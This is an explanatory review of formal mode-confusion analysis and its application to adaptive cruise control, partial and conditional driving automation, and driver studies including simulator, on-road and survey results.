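# Mode-confusion analysis applied to driver assistance and machine-learned control systems

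## What is mode confusion, and what does a formal analysis of it need?

Mode confusion occurs when a person using a machine believes it is in one mode when it is in another, or knows the mode but misjudges what the machine does in it. A mode is a set of machine states in which the machine behaves the same way towards its user, though researchers disagree about borderline cases. For example, a car is in one mode with cruise control on and another with it off, whatever its speed.

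In a formal mode-confusion analysis, an analyst writes down what the machine does and what its user believes it does, then has a program search for points where the two descriptions differ. The method developed around autopilots and similar automation, whose designers specify the modes in writing. Cars now steer and brake for part of a journey, and some machines run on learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from written rules. How much of the method applies to these machines depends on what it requires.

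For example, an autopilot in vertical-speed mode climbs at a set rate towards the altitude the pilot has commanded. If the pilot has also armed altitude-capture mode, the autopilot levels off at that altitude by itself. A pilot who wrongly believes that capture is armed will let the aircraft climb through its cleared altitude, possibly into airspace assigned to other aircraft. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews several formal studies that reproduced violations of this kind.

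An automation surprise is an event in which the machine does something its user did not expect, whatever the cause. Sources disagree about how surprise relates to confusion. Bolton and colleagues describe confusion as leading to surprise. *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) describes surprise as leading to confusion, and *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) treats confusion as a special case of surprise. Defining confusion as a state of belief and surprise as an event removes most of the difficulty. The pilot above is confused for the whole climb and surprised only when the aircraft fails to level off. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects after an electrical fault may be surprised without having been confused.

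*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes a mode error, the wrong action that follows from mode confusion, as a joint breakdown of user and system. The user loses track of the configuration, and the system interprets the same input differently in different configurations, so neither the confusion nor the error is simply the user's fault. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) argues that each added mode gives the human supervisor more to know and monitor. John Rushby and others then used model checkers, programs that search every reachable state of a formal model, to find mode problems in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani turned the approach into a general method, and Combéfis and colleagues built on their work.

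### The two models and the list of events

The analysis needs a machine model, a formal description of the machine's states and the events that move it between them. It needs a user model, which describes the states and transitions the user believes the machine has, in the same form. It also needs a list that sorts the events by who causes them and who can perceive them. Combéfis uses three classes. Commands are events the user triggers, such as moving a lever. Observations are events the machine triggers and the user perceives, such as a chime. Internal events happen inside the machine, and the user cannot perceive them.

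The list matters to the safety analysis. Two machines can have identical states and transitions, yet one can be safe and the other unsafe because a change of state makes a sound only in the first.

Of the three, the user model is the hardest to get. Researchers have tried to build one from questionnaires, but Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's objection that people's actual mental models are incomplete, unstable and without firm boundaries, which suggests they would be hard to represent as a finite list of states. An alternative is to ask what a user would have to believe in order to operate the machine without being surprised by it. An algorithm can generate the smallest such user model from the machine model, and the designers can then judge whether training and displays could plausibly teach it to users. This method doesn't establish what actual users believe, so they may still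 hold a bad model even when a good one exists.

To run the models together, a program tracks pairs of states, one for the machine and one for the user. It begins with both in their starting states. A command or an observation that both models allow changes both states, while an internal event changes only the machine's. The program visits every pair it can reach this way and compares what the machine can do next with what the user thinks can happen next. The number of pairs is at most the number of machine states multiplied by the number of user states, so for small models the search is quick and complete. If the program searches outwards from the start one step at a time, it also finds the shortest sequence of events that leads to a bad pair.

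### A gearbox with eight gears

Combéfis and colleagues illustrate the method with a semi-automatic transmission from Heymann and Degani. It has three low gears, two medium gears and three high gears, and starts in low-1. The driver uses a lever to give two commands, push-up and pull-down. Within each level the gearbox shifts up and down by itself as the speed changes. The driver can hear these shifts, so they count as observations.

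The low gears can confuse the driver because push-up shifts the car to medium from low-1 or low-2, but straight to high from low-3.

A driver might naturally think of this gearbox as having three levels, low, medium and high, with the lever moving the car one level at a time. The driver hears the automatic shifts but considers them unimportant. Running this user model alongside the machine model gives the following sequence.

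| Event | Gearbox | Driver's belief | Commands the gearbox accepts | Commands the driver thinks it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | low-1 | low | push-up | push-up |
| Shift up (heard) | low-2 | low | push-up | push-up |
| Shift up (heard) | low-3 | low | push-up | push-up |
| Push-up | high | medium | pull-down | push-up, pull-down |

The last row is a divergence. The driver believes another push on the lever will shift the car into high, but the gearbox has no such command. If the driver instead pulls the lever down, expecting low, the car goes into medium. The two models already differed at the pair (low-3, low), before the lever moved, but the available commands did not reveal the difference.

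The condition that rules this out is called full control. Write $A^c(s)$ for the commands possible in state $s$ and $A^o(s)$ for the observations possible there, counting those that become possible after internal events. A user model allows full control of a machine if, for every sequence of commands and observations that can bring the machine to state $s_M$ and the user model to state $s_U$,

$$A^c(s_M) = A^c(s_U) \quad \text{and} \quad A^o(s_M) \subseteq A^o(s_U).$$

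The user model must contain exactly the commands that the machine accepts at that point, and at least the observations that the machine can produce.

The two halves differ because the mismatches have different consequences. If the machine produces an observation that the user did not foresee, the user may not know how to respond, and the observation might be a hazard warning. If the user expects an observation that never comes, usually nothing bad happens. A user who tries a command that the machine will not accept is left waiting for a result. Combéfis concedes that a command the user does not know about causes no surprise, but he excludes this mismatch too because he wants the user to have the machine's full functions available. This makes full control somewhat stricter than safety requires, and he discusses a looser variant.

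We can use this condition to ask how much of the gearbox a driver can safely ignore. Two gears can share one state in the user model if they accept the same commands now and continue to do so after any sequence of events possible from both.

The three high gears meet the condition because they all accept only pull-down, which leads to medium. Their automatic shifts differ, since the lowest cannot shift down and the highest cannot shift up, but the condition still holds when a driver is ready for a shift that never happens. The two medium gears also meet the condition because both accept push-up and pull-down, and each lever movement has the same result from either gear.

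The three low gears can't be merged, even though they all accept only push-up. Push-up leads from low-3 to high but from low-2 to medium, and those levels accept different commands. Low-1 and low-2 both lead to medium. But after one automatic shift up, low-1 becomes low-2, where push-up still leads to medium, and low-2 becomes low-3, where it leads to high. The smallest adequate user model therefore has 5 states (one high, one medium and three low) and 14 transitions, compared with the gearbox's 8 states and 20 transitions.

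In other words, a driver without a gear indicator has to keep count of the shifts while in low, but not otherwise. A designer could remove the need to count by displaying which low gear is engaged, or by making the lever do the same thing from all three.

Combéfis and colleagues also tried a worse version, in which the shift from low-2 to low-3 makes no sound. A driver who has heard one shift up may now be in either gear. Pushing the lever will bring the car to medium or to high, and no user model can settle which, because the sequence of events that the driver perceives is the same in both cases. Their program failed to build an adequate model and returned a sequence of nine events that exposes the problem. (A shorter one exists; the program happened to search depth first.)

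When the shifts are audible, an adequate user model exists but the driver has the wrong one, so a better manual or training could help. When a shift is silent, no adequate model exists to teach, so someone has to change the machine or its display.

### Commands that always work

Full control compares which commands are available but does not directly check what they do, so for some machines there is very little to check. Combéfis and colleagues tested a model of a video recorder with 3,352 states, and its smallest adequate user model had two states. The recorder accepts every command whenever it is on, so a user who knows only this satisfies the condition while understanding almost nothing about the machine.

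A car is more like the recorder than the gearbox, because the steering wheel and pedals work whether or not an assistance function is running. A driver could therefore have full control in the formal sense and still be wrong about whether the assistance function is steering. For machines of this sort, Combéfis and colleagues label each machine state with its mode and treat the label as a command. The user model then has to get the mode right at every step, and mode confusion is possible wherever the same perceived sequence of events can end in two different modes.

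Combéfis applied the idea to part of an autopilot model. Its speed logic had four modes, including one that holds the current airspeed and one that maintains a target airspeed. An internal event could switch the autopilot from the first to the second with no action by the pilot and no visible sign, so the analysis flagged the pair as a potential confusion. His remedy was to display a variable that distinguishes them. However, displaying more variables gives the pilot more to read. Another fragment of the same autopilot had 7,680 states, and with nothing displayed, its smallest user model had 25 states and 180 transitions. With all the speed and direction variables displayed, the model had only one state, so the pilot had nothing to remember, but it had 10,270 transitions, most of them tied to particular displayed values.

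These results depend on several simplifications. Combéfis models one machine and one user, with a finite number of states, and ignores how long anything takes. The model includes the surroundings only through the events they cause in the machine. It also assumes that the user never misses an observation, so the driver hears every chime. That assumption is easier to accept for a pilot with a checklist and a colleague than for a driver an hour into a motorway journey.

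### From gearboxes to automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 2 and 3 matter most for mode confusion. Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise throughout. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals a takeover request. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for, including roads, weather and speeds.

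Some of this fits the formal scheme easily. Switching an assistance function on is a command, and a takeover request is an observation. When a function switches itself off without a signal, that is an internal event, like the gearbox's silent shift.

All of this assumes that someone can write down the machine model. The gearbox example makes that assumption easy to overlook, because its eight gears and twenty transitions fit on one page. The autopilot came with logic tables that Combéfis could translate by hand. The search through pairs of states is exhaustive only for the model, and Bolton and colleagues point out that an invalid model can yield problems the real system does not have and miss problems it does. An assistance function with a documented state diagram gives the analyst a starting point, but a controller trained on driving data may come with no list of modes, and perhaps nobody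 can write one.

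## What has the analysis found in driver assistance with explicit modes?

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver set and slows to keep its distance from a slower car ahead. The international standard ISO 15622 lists the system's modes and the events that switch between them, so an analyst can write down much of the machine model without guessing.

### Seven modes in a standard

Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* (2020), translated the 2018 edition of the standard into a formal model that leaves out displays. They argue that even a perfect display will not prevent confusion if the modes change unpredictably, and that it helps to find such changes before anyone designs the display.

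Their model has seven modes. The system can be in Off or Standby, or in Error after a fault. In Speed Control it holds the set speed, and in Following it keeps its distance from the car ahead. It switches to whichever of these two gives the lower speed. It enters Hold when the car ahead stops, and Override while the driver presses the accelerator. The only variable the driver can see is the car's speed. Each event pairs an input from the driver with an input from the surroundings, either of which can be empty. Where the standard doesn't specify the next mode, the model includes every possibility.

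Byrnes and Sturton ask how much a driver would have to keep track of to predict the next mode, even with a perfect understanding of the standard. They do not use a user model in the earlier sense. They express the question as four properties, in which $m$ is the current mode and $m'$ the next one, $u$ is the driver's input, and $e$ is the input from the surroundings. The values of all the system's variables are $v$, and those the driver can see are $\hat{v}$. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark two separate runs of the same system.

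"Direct mode changes only" requires the mode to stay the same when the driver does nothing:

$$u_1 = \text{nil} \rightarrow m_1 = m_1'$$

If this fails, the driver has to watch the traffic and keep count of hidden timers to know the mode.

Determinism requires the same next mode whenever everything else is the same:

$$(m_1 = m_2) \wedge (u_1 = u_2) \wedge (e_1 = e_2) \wedge (v_1 = v_2) \rightarrow m_1' = m_2'$$

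If this fails, even a driver who could see every variable in the system could not predict where it will go.

Consistent behaviour is the same condition with the visible values $\hat{v}$ in place of $v$. It fails when something the driver cannot see, such as a timer, determines the next mode.

Operator authority ignores the surroundings and the variables. From a given mode, a given button or pedal must always lead to the same mode:

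$$(m_1 = m_2) \wedge (u_1 = u_2) \wedge (u_1 \neq \text{nil}) \rightarrow m_1' = m_2'$$

Checking determinism, consistent behaviour and operator authority requires comparing two runs, because no single run can violate these properties. Suppose a driver presses a button in Hold and the system enters Following. That step is a problem only if, in another run, the driver presses the same button in the same circumstances and the system enters Speed Control. Standard model checking tests one run at a time, so Byrnes and Sturton put two copies of the cruise control into one model and state the property about the pair, a technique called self-composition. The checker can then find a violation as a reachable step of the combined model.

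They also rank these three properties by strength, with operator authority implying consistent behaviour, which in turn implies determinism. The formulas as written support only the second implication. Operator authority covers only the steps on which the driver does something, so a timer that runs out while the driver does nothing can violate consistent behaviour without violating operator authority.

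### From a violation to a crash

The analysis has three phases. In the first, a model checker called UCLID looks for a violation of each property. When it finds one, a script adds that case to the property as an exception and runs the checker again, until it finds no more. Because the model is finite, the process ends with a complete list of violations. In an earlier analysis of an aircraft flight guidance system, Butler and colleagues checked conditions they had picked out by hand, with no guarantee that they had found them all.

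The second phase models the driver as a table that gives an ideal action for each combination of goal, traffic situation and believed mode. For example, a driver who wants to go straight and sees the car ahead slow down does nothing if they believe the system is in Following, but brakes if they believe it is in Speed Control.

In the third phase, this driver shares a road with one car in front and one behind. There are eight scenarios, because the driver either goes straight or changes lanes while each of the other cars either speeds up or slows down. The driver acts on the mode they believe the car is in, notices the mistake after 1.5 seconds (a delay based on takeover experiments) and corrects it. A second checker, dReach, uses the equations of motion to compute the starting conditions from which the car avoids a collision. Byrnes and Sturton call the violation dangerous if confusion makes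 this set smaller than it is for an unconfused driver.

They found 116 violations, 62 of them dangerous. Each violation counts once, under the weakest property it breaks.

| Property broken | Violations | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 116 | 62 |

Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations to seven ambiguities in the standard and proposed a repair for each. A violation can have more than one cause, so the columns below add up to more than the totals above.

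| Ambiguity | Violations | Dangerous | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which active mode follows Standby | 2 | 2 | Always enter Speed Control first |
| Which active mode follows Override | 2 | 2 | Return to the previous mode |
| When and where the system leaves Hold | 54 | 25 | Specify every automatic exit; go to Standby if the driver exits |
| Which of several simultaneous events wins | 60 | 25 | Errors first, then the driver, then everything else |
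| When the Hold timer runs out | 4 | 3 | Leave it to the display |
| Unnoticed entry into Error | 50 | 11 | Leave it to the display |
| Switching between Following and Speed Control | 4 | 4 | Leave it to the display |

For simultaneous events, the paper reports 32 dangerous cases in its text but 25 in its tally. In a typical conflict of this kind, the system is in Speed Control and the car ahead slows down just as the driver presses cancel. The system could switch to Following because of the traffic or to Standby because of the driver, and the standard does not specify which.

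A gap in the standard's rules for leaving Hold could lead to a collision. Suppose a car has stopped behind another in a queue and the system is in Hold. The standard permits a return to an active mode, either automatically or at the driver's request, but does not specify the conditions for the return or which mode the system enters. The system can therefore violate determinism by going to Following in one run and to Speed Control in another, with the same traffic, hidden variables and driver input.

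Suppose the driver expects Following and gets Speed Control. The car in front creeps forward and stops again. In Following, the driver would not need to act, so they do nothing while the car accelerates towards the set speed. Byrnes and Sturton start the cars 4.5 metres apart and allow acceleration of up to 2.87 m/s² and braking of up to 4.33 m/s². A car accelerating that hard from a standstill covers 3.2 metres in the 1.5 seconds before its driver reacts, and needs another 2.1 metres to stop. The driver hits the car in front unless it has moved forward by almost a metre. In their own simulations, this mismatch is dangerous in six of the eight scenarios, including all four in which the driver goes straight.

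The system can also leave Hold without driver input, because a timer switches it to Standby if the car in front stays stopped for too long. A driver who misses the change will wait for their own car to move off with the queue, but the system does not do this in Standby.

I wouldn't read the figure of 62 as a forecast of accidents.

A violation counts as dangerous if confusion removes any safe starting condition, however rare, and the modelled cars can start 4.5 metres apart at up to 40 m/s, a gap of about a tenth of a second. On the other hand, real drivers may take much longer than 1.5 seconds to notice that they have the mode wrong. The 46 violations of determinism are also in the standard rather than in a particular car. A manufacturer has to pick some exit from Hold, and the finished car may then behave the same way every time. The drivers confused would be those who change cars, since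 two compliant cars can respond differently to the same button.

Adaptive cruise control is designed to react to traffic without driver input, so a system with Following and Speed Control as separate modes has to break the "direct mode changes only" property. If the analyst counts them as one active mode, switching between them is no longer a mode change. The number of flaws therefore depends partly on how the analyst groups states into modes, but the driver sees only the grouping on the display.

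### Which states can share a label?

*Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) starts from that grouping. Its machine model, described as typical of cars at the time, has six states. The main button switches the system from off to armed, ready for the driver to set a speed. The set button starts speed control, and gap control takes over when there is a slower car ahead. Braking switches the system to cancelled, which keeps the set speed in memory. Pressing the accelerator switches it to override until the driver releases the pedal.

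Two states are compatible, meaning they can share a label on the display, if they meet three conditions:

- (a) They belong to the same displayed mode.
- (b) Every driver action available in one is available in the other.
- (c) The same event leads from both to states that again meet (a) and (b).

This is close to the rule for which gears a driver could merge in the gearbox.

| State | Set button | Resume button | Press accelerator | Release accelerator |
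|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | speed control | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Cancelled | speed control | speed control | no effect | no effect |
| Override | no effect | no effect | already pressed | previous active state |
| Speed control | no effect | no effect | override | no effect |
| Gap control | no effect | no effect | override | no effect |

The 2010 edition of ISO 15622 describes three modes: off, standby and active. Eom and Lee first grouped the armed, cancelled and override states under standby. The grouping failed because pressing resume starts the system from cancelled but does nothing from armed, though the display looks the same in both. They describe a driver who presses resume while the system is armed and believes the cruise control is on. When another car cuts in, the driver waits for the system to brake, but it doesn't.

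Speed control and gap control pass the compatibility test because every driver action has the same result in both. A driver can therefore ignore the difference between them when using the buttons and pedals, although that same difference is dangerous in Byrnes and Sturton's collision model. The test compares what the driver can do in each mode, but does not check whether the car will brake for the traffic ahead.

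Eom and Lee tried two repairs. In the first, they changed the display to give armed, cancelled and override separate labels, which makes five modes. In the second, they changed the machine by removing the armed and override modes, so that the main button starts speed control at once and pressing either pedal cancels the cruise control. The display for this machine needs only three labels, which are off, cancelled and active. Both designs pass the compatibility test. For comparison, they kept a conventional four-mode display, which separates armed from cancelled but fails the test because it shows override as active.

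### Forty drivers and three displays

Eom and Lee compared the designs in a fixed-base simulator with 40 licensed drivers aged 20 to 65 who had little experience of cruise control. After practising, each participant drove with all three displays, in varying orders, while the lane-keeping system steered. The route was about 18 kilometres long and included ten events, such as a car cutting in, a red light and a construction sign. After each event the experimenter covered the display, paused the simulation and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered the display and asked again.

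Without looking, participants named the right mode 83.5% of the time with both the five-mode and four-mode displays, and 95.5% with the redesigned machine. After looking, they were right 90% of the time with the five-mode display, 91.8% with the four-mode display and 99% with the redesigned machine. The difference between the four-mode and five-mode displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.394), but the redesigned machine did significantly better than both. All 40 participants preferred the redesigned machine, and 35 rated the five-mode display worst.

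The display that passed the formal test did no better than the one that failed it. One reason is that the flaw it fixed, showing the override state as active, had caused few errors. The five-mode display also gave drivers more definitions to learn, and 25 drivers reported mixing them up. Armed was the hardest mode to understand. Looking at the display reduced the share of participants who took armed for active from 35% to 9%, but raised the share who took it for cancelled from 11% to 26%. The armed and cancelled labels were in similar colours, orange and red, and many participants did not know how the modes differed. Changing the machine worked better than changing the display because it removed states that drivers would otherwise have had to recognise.

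Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, since a participant with three possible answers has fewer ways to be wrong. The table below uses Eom and Lee's confusion tables to divide the wrong answers given without looking, out of 400 for each design, by whether the participant was wrong about the system being active.

| Type of mistake | Five modes | Four modes | Redesigned machine |
|---|---|---|---|
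| Confused one inactive mode with another | 35 | 27 | 1 |
| Thought it was inactive when it was active | 11 | 27 | 4 |
| Thought it was active when it was inactive | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 66 | 66 | 18 |

The third kind of mistake is probably the most dangerous, because the driver expects braking that will not come. Participants made it 13 times with the redesigned machine and 12 times with the four-mode display, out of 250 occasions each. After looking at the display, they still made it four times with the redesign and once with the four-mode display. These numbers are too small to show which design is better, and the comparison is inexact because the four-mode display also counts override as active. The redesign may encourage the mistake, since a driver who accelerates to overtake now has to remember to press resume afterwards.

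### Modes that feel alike

The armed and cancelled modes are hard to tell apart partly because the system responds identically in both to everything except the resume button. Horiguchi, Fukuju and Sawaragi (2006) had used this kind of similarity to measure possible mode confusion in *An Estimation Method of Possible Mode Confusion in Human Work*. They assume that people judge a machine's mode partly by how it responds to them. As Eom and Lee describe the method, it encodes each mode as a vector of responses to the user's inputs, and the distance between two vectors indicates how easily a user could confuse the modes. Horiguchi and his colleagues compared these distances for adaptive cruise control with the results of a simulator experiment.

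The remedy is to add outputs to modes that would otherwise respond alike. In *Differentiation of input-output relations to facilitate user's correct awareness of operating mode* (2007), the same researchers develop this into a design guideline, reasoning that people act on a machine partly to find out what it is doing. Twelve of Eom and Lee's participants did something like this when they got confused while using the five-mode display, switching the system off and on again to deal with the confusion.

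A 2003 experiment by Furukawa and colleagues on a cruise control with separate high-speed and low-speed modes gives a reason not to judge a design only by how tidy its formal model is. According to Eom and Lee's summary, a clear visual display of the system's state greatly reduced confusion. Letting the speed ranges of the two modes overlap also improved drivers' awareness of the mode, even though drivers can then no longer tell the mode from their speed alone. Perhaps the overlap let drivers change mode when they chose to rather than when they crossed a speed boundary.

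Heymann and Degani extended the modelling beyond adaptive cruise control in *Automated driving aids* (2013). They described a series of systems, from ordinary cruise control to versions that stop and restart the car and keep it centred in its lane. They then examined what each added function would require of the display. They did not test their proposed displays on drivers.

### A BMW on the road

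An outside assessor of a car with several assistance functions may have little to work from except the owner's manual. The Dutch government wanted to know whether the authority that approves cars for sale could assess how those cars interact with their drivers. In response, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf for sources of mode confusion in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*. SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", is an engineering standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

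The BMW's Distance Control is adaptive cruise control. Assisted Driving Mode adds steering while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and Assisted Driving Mode Plus lets drivers take their hands off the wheel if they keep watching the road. Both assisted modes are partial automation. Personal Pilot is conditional automation for motorway queues below 60 km/h, and it lets the driver attend to other things.

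The TNO team drew a state diagram from the manual. The manual omitted some transitions, such as which mode the car enters after Personal Pilot, so the testers drove the car to find out. For two transitions, the team also drew interaction diagrams, which trace every message and action between the automation, its display and the driver. A message can fail because the car does not send it or because the driver misses or misunderstands it. The driver's inputs to the car can fail in similar ways. The team listed these possible failures and looked for them on the road.

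One of the interaction diagrams was wrong. According to the manual, the car "automatically" offers its hands-off mode once the conditions are right, and the team took this to mean that the car would switch by itself and show a new icon. On the road, the display only showed that the mode was ready, and the testers at first wondered why it was not activating. It started when the driver let go of the wheel. The display's message mentioned keeping one's hands in a comfortable position near the wheel but did not directly tell the driver to let go.

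In the formal method's terms, the team had recorded a command as an internal event and an observation that did not occur. The manual describes green lights on the steering wheel in both assisted modes, but in the test car they stayed off even with the setting switched on. A program could have searched the team's first diagram exhaustively without finding either error.

### An accelerator that did nothing

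In another test, Personal Pilot had been active for only a few seconds when the queue began to move and the car signaled the driver to take over immediately. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. His hands were touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect a grip. (The team's test log records that he was not touching it at all.) Once he gripped the wheel firmly, the accelerator worked.

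The car followed UN Regulation 157, which lets the accelerator deactivate such a system only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that calling this a flaw in the car would make the regulation a possible cause of mode confusion. They suggest that the car could have sounded a warning to grip the wheel. Other drivers in the tests took over without difficulty, but they did not urgently need the pedals and reached for the wheel first.

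In this BMW, the accelerator overrides Distance Control and Assisted Driving Mode, and in the hands-off mode it suspends Distance Control until the driver releases the pedal. A driver could reasonably conclude that the accelerator always works, but this is false in Personal Pilot. A machine model that included the grip condition would expose this mismatch between the driver's belief and the car's behavior in a few steps.

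Personal Pilot was driving at about 25 km/h when a message about roadworks on the head-up display announced that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took this for a preliminary reminder, but a takeover request suddenly followed, with a sound and flashing lights. The driver responded promptly because they happened to be watching the road. The manual does not specify how much time a driver has to take over, and the TNO team thinks it may be only five to ten seconds, or less.

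Basic divergence analysis would find nothing wrong here, because the message and the takeover request are both observations, and a driver who expects them in that order has a correct user model. The mistake concerns the time between them, which the model leaves out. The team's diagram, based on the manual, had included a countdown.

This evidence comes from a few drives in one car, with testers who knew what they were looking for. It shows that such confusions can happen, but not how often. Van der Ploeg and colleagues left open how to find every interaction that could cause confusion and did not calculate the risk of harm.

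### What the models assume about sensing

In all of these models, the car responds correctly to the traffic around it. Byrnes and Sturton treat a car stopping in front as an input to the system and do not model the system failing to notice it. Their Error mode does not cover this case, because a system that has missed a car has no error to report. Eom and Lee's simulated car has two virtual sensors, but none of their ten events depends on a sensor missing something. The TNO diagrams cover the car misreading the driver's grip on the wheel but not misreading the road, although sensing failures are a standard concern of SOTIF.

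The BMW's manual gives examples of what this omits. Distance Control may not detect two-wheeled vehicles, and it does not slow down for pedestrians, crossing traffic or oncoming vehicles. If the car comes up behind a motorcycle it has not detected, the display still correctly shows that Distance Control is active, and the driver believes that it is. The car does not brake, even though the machine model and the user model agree on the mode and on every available command.

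An analyst could add an internal event in which the system stops detecting the vehicle ahead. However, if that event could happen at any time, the program would report a possible divergence whenever the car was following another. The report would be correct, but it would not help a designer decide which cases to fix, because the search finds possible divergences without estimating how likely they are.

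## Do drivers know which mode they are in?

Researchers have to observe drivers to find out whether they actually lose track of the mode, because a formal analysis can only show that it is possible. Eom and Lee could pause their simulator and ask drivers which mode they thought they were in. On a real road, researchers have to infer what drivers believe from their actions and words, or question them afterwards.

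### The first road studies

According to *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024), three earlier studies all found that drivers were not sufficiently aware of which functions were active after a change of mode, even when the display showed it. In the first, published in *Autonomous driving systems* (2017), the situation awareness researcher Mica Endsley kept a diary of her six months with a Tesla Model S. In the second, *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues observed other people using Tesla's Autopilot. The third was an on-road study of partial automation by Wilson and colleagues (2020).

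Some drivers in the Banks study did not realise that Autopilot was on, while some of Wilson's participants believed the steering was automated when it was not. The second mistake is worse because it leaves nobody steering.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, add that Wilson's participants often noticed a mode change from the car's speed rather than from the display. A driver expected the car to slow down, and realised that the system was off when the car didn't. Drivers also missed an accidental switch-off that came with a sound. In the formal models, drivers are assumed to hear every such sound.

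These studies are good evidence that such mistakes happen in traffic. But they are several years old, and the cars and their displays have changed since, so they don't reliably indicate how common the mistakes are today.

### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

In the newer on-road study, Kim and colleagues at Delft and Chalmers universities had 16 people drive a modified Volvo XC90 on a city highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. All of them regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and none worked for a carmaker. The car offered manual driving, a Level 2 function and a Level 3 function. At Level 3, a concealed driver in the back seat drove the car, rather than software, and a second concealed researcher ran the display, an arrangement known as a Wizard-of-Oz study.

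Before driving began, the test leader explained both functions and told drivers that they had to keep their hands on the wheel in Level 2 but not in Level 3. Each drive lasted about 45 minutes, and the drivers commented aloud as they drove. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a different display.

| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
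| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 15 (the text gives 4) |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

The accidental switch-offs are the clearest cases of mode confusion. Three drivers touched the brake, or overrode the set speed with the accelerator, and noticed only some time later that Level 2 was off. They did not understand why it had switched off, and they accidentally switched it off again. In divergence analysis, this means their user model lacked a transition that the machine had.

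Three other observations concern the moment after a takeover request. The car always went from Level 3 to manual driving, but two of the three drivers had been using Level 2 beforehand and expected to return to it. A driver who believes this expects help with steering and braking that the car no longer gives. These drivers did say they were unsure, which is safer than being confidently wrong, and the confusion occurred only at the first takeover request.

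The attempts to start Level 3 resemble the driver's mistake in the gearbox example. Level 3 worked only when the car offered it, but some drivers pressed the buttons without an offer. It is unclear how many did so. The paper's table gives 15, which would be nearly every driver in the study, but its text gives four. Four fits better with the text's description of drivers trying repeatedly, since there were 19 attempts in total.

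Drivers made 16 of those 19 attempts with one of the two displays. Kim and colleagues still attribute the attempts to trial and error rather than to the display, because they found nothing in the interviews or the displays that explained the difference. Their explanation is reasonable if a few drivers made most of the attempts, but less convincing if nearly every driver made the error.

The drivers' hand positions are harder to interpret. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, apparently to test whether the car would steer. In the other nine, the driver let go. Those drivers may have thought they were in Level 3, but they may also have misunderstood the instructions or wanted to see what would happen. The three drivers who held the wheel in Level 3, which the car allowed, perhaps did so from habit, although one mentioned still trying to work out how the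 two systems differed.

Kim and her co-authors deliberately use "mode confusion" for all of these difficulties, including uncertainty about one's own duties, so not all 51 observations in the table are cases of a driver mistaking the mode. The study also could not have revealed confusion like the BMW driver's trouble with the accelerator, because the researchers told participants, for safety, not to touch the brake or the steering wheel in Level 3.

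*Mind Over Matter*, by the same three researchers, attributes such errors largely to what drivers already believed about the automation. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) found omissions, wrong actions and mode confusion whichever display drivers used, and concluded that a better display would not be enough.

There is also some evidence that the number of automation levels itself causes mode confusion. Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) compared drivers who alternated between partial and conditional automation with drivers who had only partial automation. Kim and colleagues report that the drivers who alternated lost track of the mode more and made more mode errors.

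### What drivers expect after they step in

When a driver brakes or turns the wheel, the car may switch off one automated function, all of them or none. In the Delft survey, Kim and colleagues asked 838 licensed drivers whether the driver or the car would then mainly be controlling the speed, the distance to the car ahead and the steering. They described partial and conditional automation separately and did not indicate how any real car behaves. Most respondents were in the United States and Britain, and about half had used adaptive cruise control.

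The researchers also checked the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands with partial automation, including Tesla, Toyota and Volvo, to see what each intervention switches off. The table compares the manuals with the survey answers, shown as the percentage of respondents who said that the driver would be in control.

| Driver's action | Function | Partial automation | Conditional automation | Brands that switch it off (of 9, partial automation) |
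|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses brake | Speed | 87.4% | 82.8% | 9 |
| | Distance | 84.8% | 74.1% | 9 |
| | Steering | 76.9% | 51.9% | 5 |
| Turns wheel | Speed | 46.1% | 43.4% | 0 |
| | Distance | 47.1% | 43.4% | 0 |
| | Steering | 93.9% | 85.4% | 5 |
| Presses accelerator | Speed | 86.4% | 82.3% | 5, after a long press |
| | Distance | 73.0% | 67.3% | 5, after a long press |
| | Steering | 44.4% | 40.8% | 2, after a long press |

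Nearly half of the respondents expected to have to control the speed themselves after turning the wheel, though in all nine brands the car keeps controlling it. This mistake is probably not very dangerous in most traffic, because the driver is ready to control the speed. The likely result is an automation surprise when the car speeds up by itself.

The reverse mistake was rarer but more worrying. About one respondent in eight expected the car to keep controlling its speed after the driver had braked, and about one in seven expected it to keep maintaining its distance, although no brand in the comparison does either. Nearly a quarter expected the car to keep steering, which four brands do and five do not.

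On average, fewer than 3% of the answers were "I don't know". Drivers had definite expectations, but these often differed from one driver to another. In several of these cases, two user models had about equal support, so a designer who wants to build the model that drivers already have would have to choose between them.
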